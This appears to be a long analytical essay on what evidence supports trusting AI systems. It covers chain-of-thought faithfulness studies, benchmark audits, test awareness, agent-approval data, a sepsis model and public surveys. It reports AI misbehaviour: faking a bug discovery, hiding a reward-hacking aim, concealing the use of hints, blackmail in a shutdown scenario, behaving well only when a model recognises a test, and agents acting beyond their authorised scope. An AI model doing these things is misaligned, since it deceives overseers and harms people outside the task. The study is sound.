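*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that Chen's method mistakes incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. A model's computation is spread over many parts that work at the same time, so no short text could include all of it. A model that leaves out the hint may still have given some of its real reasons.

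Researchers first ran the usual hint test on three small models, which failed to mention the hint at least 80 per cent of the time. In those cases, they then replaced all of the written reasoning with three dots. If the model's answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent for one combination of model and hint.

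They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning. Let *p*(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after it receives a certain question and a certain piece of reasoning. The indirect effect of the hint is

*p*(original question, reasoning written with the hint) − *p*(original question, original reasoning).

The first term combines a question that contains no hint with reasoning that the hint has influenced. If the difference is positive, the reasoning moves the model towards the hinted answer even though the reasoning never mentions the hint. With the professor's hint, the effect was positive for all three models on every set of questions. Such reasoning therefore affects the answer and is not just a story that the model makes up after settling on one.

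Their other argument is weaker. When the models wrote many explanations for the same question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose, reaching nearly 90 per cent for one model with 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the models had compressed their reasons rather than misrepresented them. But if each attempt had the same independent chance of mentioning the hint, a 13 per cent chance would be enough to produce that result. Such a model would leave the hint out of 87 per cent of its explanations, and users usually read only one. For the other two models the chance stayed below one half, and more attempts hardly raised the chance of mentioning hints in metadata or visual patterns.

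Suppose the officer's model recommends a loan and cites the applicant's steady income, but a broker's note in the file also swayed it. If the income did contribute, the explanation is partly faithful by Zaman and Srivastava's standard, but the officer still needs to know about the note. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three requirements: the reasoning should be sufficient to produce the answer, the answer should depend on the reasoning, and nothing important in the question should affect the answer without passing through the reasoning. Reasoning can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. The broker's note concerns the third, and hint experiments are a reasonable way to test for it, one kind of shortcut at a time.

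Hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids this objection by looking for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first, with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and a general bias towards "yes" may be the real cause of both answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

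### Hints that take work to use

A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) tested whether models also hide their use of hints that require calculation. It repeated an experiment that Scott Emmons and colleagues ran on Google's Gemini models, this time with 11 models from six developers.

One of the complex hints has the model number the letters from A = 0 and gives the correct answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to C.

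Dhoot and Hao measured how often each model followed a hint without saying so, and subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer when given no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was never more than about 5 points. When models used a complex hint, they usually wrote out the calculation.

The models may have been less willing to follow a hint that took effort, as Dhoot and Hao acknowledge. They were probably able to, because in a separate test nearly all of them could decode such hints if they wrote out the steps. Some could also do so silently. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without any written reasoning, but most of the other models could not. As models improve, fewer tasks will presumably require them to write out their reasoning.

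Written reasoning gives the officer better evidence about a long calculation of what an applicant can afford than about whether the applicant's postcode influenced the decision, because the calculation is harder to do without writing it down.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) similarly treats complete faithfulness as more than most safety work requires. It compares chain of thought to a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, and its experiments suggest that the scratchpad may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. This may not hold for every new model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

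### Reading internal representations

A model's written reasoning is only part of what it computes. For every word it processes, it also produces long lists of numbers, called internal representations, which researchers can try to read. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from these numbers whether a model would use a planted hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted this as well as a language model that could read all of the reasoning. Once the model had finished reasoning, the probes did better than the language model. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to find where in the text the reasoning first becomes unfaithful.

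A probe can look only for something that a researcher has already trained it to find. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a more open-ended method, the Jacobian lens. For a representation *h* in the middle of the model, it calculates

softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*)).

*J* is a table of numbers describing how small changes in *h* affect the model's final representations of the current and later words, averaged over 1,000 texts. *W* turns the result into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, and the other two operations put the numbers on a standard scale. The output is a ranked list of words that *h* makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

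These lists sometimes reveal things that the model doesn't write. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in some code, failed, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the list as the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word related to deception. Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to please biased scoring systems and hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its lists even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a model without that training.

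An officer who saw "broker" high on such a list, but nowhere in the written reasons, would have cause to ask about the note. She could learn much less from an empty list. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single words or pieces of words, and the part of the model's representations it captures accounts for at most a tenth of their variation. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't claim that all deceptive reasoning passes through this part, and a well-practised habit might not.

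The words also need interpretation, because the same word can accompany dishonesty or good judgement. "Fake" appeared when the model invented a bug, but also when a different Claude model correctly suspected that some search results were forged. Before relying on the lens to decide whether a model is deceptive, people would need to know how often it raises false alarms in ordinary use and how often it misses real deception. So far the evidence is mostly individual cases, a few models with planted faults, and some comparisons with models that lack them. The officer couldn't use the method herself, because it requires access to the model's internals.

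### What a benchmark score is evidence of

The officer's bank may prefer to look at test results. Developers usually report how their models score on *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied *construct validity*, the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. They had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

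One example is a mathematics benchmark that reuses questions from a school competition. Students can't use calculators in the competition, so the questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score therefore doesn't show how well a model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

More than three quarters of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31 per cent of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only about half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, though a benchmark can be valid without such evidence. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who examined the same paper agreed only moderately.

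Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. If the bank's model correctly predicts repayment for 95 of 100 high scorers, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 89 to 98 per cent. The bank makes money above 91 per cent, so this result doesn't settle whether it should lend.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how to use the scores themselves to check validity. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, and their scores should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities. This check is useful, but it can't replace a comparison with real use, because a model trained on the answers to all of the mathematics benchmarks would also do well on all of them.

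### Two audits of coding tests

Flaws of this kind have affected some of the most widely used tests of AI. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives the code and a description of a problem, and succeeds if its fix passes tests that it can't see. Software engineers checked the problems in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with another name would fail. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

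OpenAI chose these problems because o3 had struggled with them, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 of the 138 problems are flawed, which is 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. A programmer who solved every problem except the flawed ones would score about 84 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent, which left little room for the benchmark to show further improvement.

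The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a short piece of one problem's description, the model reproduced the official solution. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a comment from another solution word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a problem's details when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes.

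OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. AI agents supervised by researchers identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249.

The best model passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If 30 per cent were broken, at most 70 per cent were sound, so the model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. In 9.4 per cent of all tasks, the engineers named the main fault as tests that checked too little and let incomplete solutions through. A flawed benchmark can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and one can't correct the score just by adding or subtracting the broken tasks.

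OpenAI isn't a neutral judge of these benchmarks, because it competes on them with the other developers. But it published examples that outsiders can check, and the audits also cast doubt on results it had reported for its own models.

### When a model recognises a test

Even a test with perfect tasks can mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. A language model can detect signs that a situation is artificial, whereas an ordinary credit-scoring model calculates the same result from the same data, wherever the data come from.

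Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves at a rate *f* when it doesn't. If it recognises a share *r* of the test cases, the tester will see it misbehave at a rate of

(1 − *r*)*f*.

A model that misbehaves 7 per cent of the time, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, will appear to misbehave only 0.7 per cent of the time. Running more tests of the same kind will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 7 per cent.

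Gurnee and colleagues measured this effect in one scenario, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's emails. From the emails, it could learn that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test.

The researchers then suppressed the internal representations linked to words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The model now said only 3 per cent of the time that it was in a test, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 per cent). From the original 180 runs, a tester could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the blackmail rate was below 1.7 per cent, if the runs had been independent.

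The experiment shows that recognising a test can be one cause of this model's good behaviour, so the 180 clean runs were weaker evidence than they seemed. It does not show that the model would blackmail people 7 per cent of the time in real life, because the runs used six versions of one contrived story and suppressing so many representations may have disturbed the model in other ways. Even with those representations suppressed, the model refused in 167 runs, usually because it considered blackmail wrong.

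Recognising a test can also distort the results when the test measures ability. When GPT-5.2 added the parameter it remembered, it wrote in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A customer who asked for the same repair might not have wanted the parameter.

### Checking one kind of evidence with the other

In this case, OpenAI noticed the problem with the test results because it could read the model's stated reasoning. Internal representations can also expose such problems, as they did in the blackmail scenario.

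Evaluations can also check a model's stated reasoning, as the hint experiments do. But these evaluations have the usual weaknesses, including the possibility that the model recognises the experiment and writes more openly than it otherwise would.

An admission in the reasoning is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose a broker's note sways the officer's model in 20 of every 100 applications. If the model admits this in 25 per cent of those cases, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints, she will read five admissions. The note will also have swayed 15 of the other 95 applications, so when the model admits nothing, the chance that the note swayed it is still about 16 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before she read the reasoning. At the 89.9 per cent rate of the best model in Young's experiment, the chance would fall to about 2.5 per cent. That figure may be too optimistic,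 because Young's hints were easier to notice than a note in a long file might be.

When stated reasoning leaves out an influence of this kind, it usually makes the model look better than it is. Errors in test results can make a model look better or worse, and they are easier to discover, at least in principle. Engineers can read a test and find that it rejects correct solutions, and a bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repay. Nobody can directly compare a model's stated reasons with its true ones. Researchers can plant a cause, remove a step from the stated reasoning, or read part of the model's internal computation, but each method covers only what they thought to look for or could measure.

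Another advantage of repayment records is that they come from real applicants, not from a test the model could recognise. But the bank can collect them only by lending.

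## Deployed systems and public surveys

Software companies collect records of use much faster than a bank builds up a repayment record, which may take years. Many people now use AI agents, which can run programs, edit files and send messages on their behalf. The company behind an agent can count how often users approve or stop the agent's actions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users had to approve every action, but they could switch on automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

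| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. For automatic approval, "new" means fewer than 50 sessions and "experienced" means about 750.

Anthropic takes the rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust. It thinks interruptions rise because experienced users switch from approving each step beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong.

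### Trust, habit or better supervision?

The change looks like trust because it is gradual, as one would expect if people learned from experience. Anthropic's staff also intervened less as the agent improved. Its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Warranted trust would look roughly like this, but people also have fewer reasons to intervene when an agent makes fewer mistakes, whether or not they trust it.

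Some of the rise from 20 to 40 per cent between new and experienced users may also reflect who kept using the agent rather than anyone's change of mind. The data on approvals and interruptions cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent's work had presumably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

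The longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas one would expect jumps if users' trust closely followed the quality of the model. Users may need weeks to notice an improvement, or they may have been getting used to the agent.

The figures for interruptions are weaker evidence of supervision than they look. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one. Once she switches to automatic approval, she has to interrupt it instead, so interruptions would rise even if she watched no more closely than before. People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with oversight. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent when users had enough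 help to continue alone. (Claude sorted these reasons itself.)

Some users may have little to lose. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. By Coleman's condition, a programmer who can undo a bad change in a minute could sensibly approve everything without thinking highly of the agent.

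In the same sample, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving several hundred steps one by one is tedious, so people supervise individual steps least on the tasks where a mistake is probably hardest to spot later.

The agent does some of the supervising by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A user who turns on automatic approval may be trusting the agent both to write good code and to ask when it is unsure. Whether it asks when it should is harder to judge from experience, because the user rarely learns about the times it should have asked and didn't.

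The best evidence that users approve requests out of habit comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, which isn't careless in itself because most requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude asks them to approve, so they seem to read the plans and approve permission requests without reading them.

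To test how carefully people review permission requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work. In each session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent once they had seen 50 or more requests.

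The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own code to lose. In the Berlin experiment with the virtual ramp, people checked more when they could fall further, so programmers may be more careful when their own code is at risk. Anthropic also published the figures to promote a feature that replaces manual approval with an automated check, so it had a reason to favor them. But even programmers who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did would miss more than half of them.

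If so, a user who switches to automatic approval gives up less protection than it seems. Someone who approves 300 requests without reading them depends on the agent about as much as someone who has turned the requests off, although only the second person would count towards the 40 per cent.

People also stop checking because they run out of time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company were working six times as many hours as its employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many of them now build tools to monitor the agents instead, which is a form of supervision that depends on the tools.

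So experienced users *rely* on the agent more. Some of them also trust it more and some supervise it better, but click counts can't distinguish these groups from people who have stopped paying attention. The experiment that Jacovi and colleagues proposed could do this by giving consenting users a slightly worse agent for a week, without announcing when, and seeing who starts checking again.

Anthropic's bolder conclusion is that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the longest turns, around 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but acknowledges that the two figures measure different things. METR's estimate is also for a success rate of 50 per cent. At that rate, leaving an agent alone is worthwhile only if the harm from a failure is smaller than the benefit of a success.

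### A record from other hospitals

Programmers can at least watch their agent work on their own code, but hospitals often buy a system because it performed well elsewhere.

The best-known example, now historical, is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals, developed the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

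Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Guessing would achieve 0.5. They found 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Of every 1,000 stays in Michigan, about 66 involved sepsis. At a typical setting, the model would have raised an alert in 181 of the 1,000 stays. Only 22 of those patients had sepsis, and the model missed the other 44. Doctors would have had to examine about eight patients for each sepsis case they found, and they were already treating most of those 22 without the model.

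Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. That is a reasonable instruction, but it means Epic's figures were never evidence of how an untuned model would perform in Michigan. In 2022 the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. A model trained this way has no track record until someone tests it at that hospital.

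Later work suggests that the original record had another fault. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), also in Michigan, found that the model scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The score fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model may have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered. Doctors want a warning before they suspect sepsis, and at that stage the model was hardly better than chance.

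### People who never chose the agent

Sepsis patients at least had a doctor who could ignore the alert. In 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme that covers nearly everyone who lives in Australia. Those people had never agreed to depend on the agent, and most had probably never heard of it. In Luhmann's terms, they faced a danger rather than a risk. Neither a log of the agent's users nor a survey of satisfied customers would include them.

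Coleman's condition shows why this matters when deciding whether to release an agent. Suppose a developer gains 1,000 whenever its agent completes a task, and each failure does 10,000 of harm, the same figures as for the bank's loans. If the developer bears all the harm, it should let the agent act only when the chance of success is above 91 per cent. If outsiders bear nine tenths of the harm, the developer loses only 1,000 per failure and its threshold falls to 50 per cent. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the developer would then gain an average of 600 per task while outsiders lost an average of 1,800.

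Real developers also face investigations, lawsuits and lost customers, and these sometimes change what they do. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company gave up, or at least postponed, the income from a new product.

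This is a good example of distrust as Jacovi and colleagues define it. OpenAI had reason to believe that the model couldn't keep one particular contract, and declined to depend on it. The model's ability to do useful work wasn't the issue. The decision also came from the party best placed to make it, since customers can see whether an agent finished their task but will often not know where else it went on the way. (Staying within scope is also a contract that users seldom think to write down.)

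A user's own good experience is therefore weak evidence on this point. If she has run an agent for 750 sessions without a breach of its limits, and would certainly have noticed one, she can be 95 per cent confident that it breaches them in no more than about 0.4 per cent of sessions like hers. That may well be good enough for her, but across a million sessions a rate of 0.4 per cent would mean about 4,000 breaches, many of which would affect people who weren't using the agent.

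### The people a decision is about

Researchers rarely ask loan and job applicants about trust, though these applicants are easier to find than the people whose files an agent might open. In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven people who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions. Five had applied for a job, one for access to a service and one for a loan. The researchers also interviewed seven people who develop or manage the AI systems used in such decisions.

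Both groups, like the theorists, said that trust requires positive expectations and something at stake. Some added that the task has to be complex, because a person who can easily judge the answer doesn't need trust. They differed widely on what they considered a risk. The loan applicant mentioned the dating app Tinder, where they sometimes felt that "the algorithm says that I am ugly". An experiment that offers a $2 bonus would not capture this kind of vulnerability.

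The developers cared about being open with their clients about how they prepared data and built the system. None of the seven applicants mentioned this in connection with trust, but they did want to be able to respond. The loan applicant wanted a chance to "negotiate and influence" the decision, and others felt that the system had filtered them out or turned them into statistics. One applicant doubted that explanations help even the officials who use the system, since officials with enough time to read them "would have made the decision themselves in the first place".

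A bank could publish the accuracy of its credit-scoring model and explain every refusal, yet still leave an applicant unable to do anything about a mistake. He might reasonably trust a less accurate lender more if it let him correct an error in his file.

The interviews also show how much people's trust in a system depends on other people. Some developers said clients who trust the team trust its product before it is built. Several applicants valued official certificates, but only from organisations they already trusted. One applicant would have accepted a decision made entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, but distrusted a mixture of the two, because nobody had defined the person's role or whether their judgement took priority over the machine's output.

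Continued use doesn't necessarily show that people trust a system. One developer said that if users keep using a system and few complain, "we can consider that trust is not broken", but another pointed out that users may follow a recommendation because they have no alternative.

Vereschak et al. recruited some of their participants from colleagues and friends, and four of the seven applicants had a background in computing or engineering. A study of fourteen people can identify concerns, but it can't show how common they are among loan applicants.

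### Asking thousands of people

Surveys can reach far more people than fifty-minute interviews can, but they give researchers less opportunity to ask what each person means. In 2025, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, published *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 49,000 people answered that year's developer survey by Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other questions, which runs the survey annually.

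| | Melbourne and KPMG | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 66% use AI regularly | 84% use AI tools or plan to |
| Question about trust | How willing are you to trust AI systems, for example to rely on their output? | How much do you trust the accuracy of AI output in your work? |
| Answer | 46% are willing | 33% trust it, 46% distrust it |

In both surveys, more people use AI than say they trust it. The gap seems to have grown. Among programmers, the share who use or plan to use AI rose from 76 to 84 per cent in a year, while the share who distrust its output rose from 31 to 46 per cent. Gillespie and colleagues compared results from 17 countries with those of a survey from before the release of ChatGPT, and likewise found that people used AI more and trusted it less.

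The developers' question is better because it specifies a type of work and a property of the output, but it doesn't specify how serious a mistake would be or which tool is meant. A programmer who finds AI excellent for tests and useless for security has to average the two or answer for whichever she worked on most recently.

Figures from 2026 mostly concern delegation. Shinde's *35% Claude Users Expect AI To Shoulder Most Work Next Year* describes Anthropic's survey of 9,700 Claude users. More than 35 per cent expected AI to be capable of most of their work within a year, and those who delegated most were also the most optimistic about their job security and pay. Their optimism may have led them to delegate, or it may have come from delegating successfully. The sample probably didn't include people who had tried Claude and given it up.

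Three outside research groups designed studies of real conversations with Claude, and Anthropic collected the data, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of about 250,000 conversations. This makes it hard to argue that people use AI only when nothing is at stake. But it doesn't show how much they trusted the answers, because a conversation ends before the user decides whether to check them.

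### What respondents mean by the word

Gillespie and colleagues found that 57 per cent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. People in emerging economies may expect more from AI, or the two groups may mean different things by trust.

Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, asked 157 people who grew up across 25 African countries to describe briefly what trust meant to them. The question didn't mention AI. Many answers combined technical words such as "reliable" with moral ones such as "honest", and they often concerned good will or loyalty. Some described trust as something both sides owe each other. One student described it as faith that others will do their best, even if the result disappoints. On that view, a person can keep trusting others after they fail, which makes little sense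 for the thin kind of trust people have in a credit score.

Risk was prominent too. For one respondent, trust meant "being able to turn my back to someone holding a weapon".

Amugongo and colleagues point out that translators use *gbekele* for "trust" in Yoruba and *tshepa* in Tswana. *Gbekele* is closer to dependability, and *tshepa* to an expectation that others will behave responsibly. Respondents to a multilingual survey can therefore be answering different questions, some about whether AI works and others about whether it behaves responsibly. The African survey avoided translation by using only English, which excluded people who don't speak it.

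In the same survey's closed questions, answers changed when a question named a specific use. Three quarters of respondents agreed that AI will benefit everyone in society, but they trusted it less for finance, government, hiring and crime, where it would use personal data, than for uses such as weather or vehicles. In medicine, 76 of the 111 respondents living in Africa trusted AI used by their local doctor or a national hospital, compared with 16 of the 46 living elsewhere. Amugongo and colleagues suggest that respondents outside Africa may know more about racial bias in medicine, or that "my local doctor" means someone familiar to those who stayed in Africa. Most respondents had links to two workshops on trust and AI, and 90 per cent had degrees, so the results are not representative of Africans in general.

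### Using what one doesn't trust

People can rationally use AI tools they say they don't trust. Suppose an AI tool saves a programmer 30 minutes when its code is right and wastes only 10 when it is wrong, because her tests catch the error. By Coleman's condition, she should use the tool if it is right more than a quarter of the time. A tool that is right half of the time saves her an average of 10 minutes per attempt, but she should still say no if Stack Overflow asks whether she trusts its accuracy.

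Her answer and her behaviour would conflict only if she skipped the tests, and some people do skip them. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66 per cent of employees who use AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent had made mistakes at work because of AI. Some of these people must also belong to the majority who aren't willing to trust AI. They may have been short of time, like the staff at Anthropic, or thought the task didn't matter much.

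Trust can also fall for more ordinary reasons as use grows. The first people to adopt a technology tend to be its admirers. As employers introduce AI for everyone, more sceptics become users, so average trust among users can fall even if nobody changes their mind. People who use AI every day also see more of its mistakes. This is healthy if they learn which outputs to check, but a single trust rating can't show whether they have.

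### Questions without a task or a loss

When a survey asks people whether they are willing to trust "AI", they have to imagine a use for it. Suppose that 70 per cent of people would trust AI to translate a menu and 20 per cent would trust it to choose whom to hire. If half of them think of translation and half think of hiring, 45 per cent will say they are willing to trust AI. If news stories then lead three quarters to think of hiring, the figure will drop to about 33 per cent, although nobody has changed their opinion of either use.

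Such a question measures people's general mood about AI and their reactions to whatever examples are being discussed at the time. A government can use the answers to learn whether people would welcome a new law, and a company can learn whether a label that mentions AI will put customers off. But the question can't measure trust in the sense of accepting a possible harm, because respondents don't know which harm they are supposed to accept.

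A public survey can't establish whether people trust AI too much, because that depends on how good the systems are at the tasks respondents had in mind. It would be far more informative to ask a loan officer whether she would approve a particular applicant on the AI's score alone, knowing that a default costs 10,000 and a review costs 300. She risks nothing by saying yes in a survey, though, so the researcher should also look at which loans she actually sent for review.
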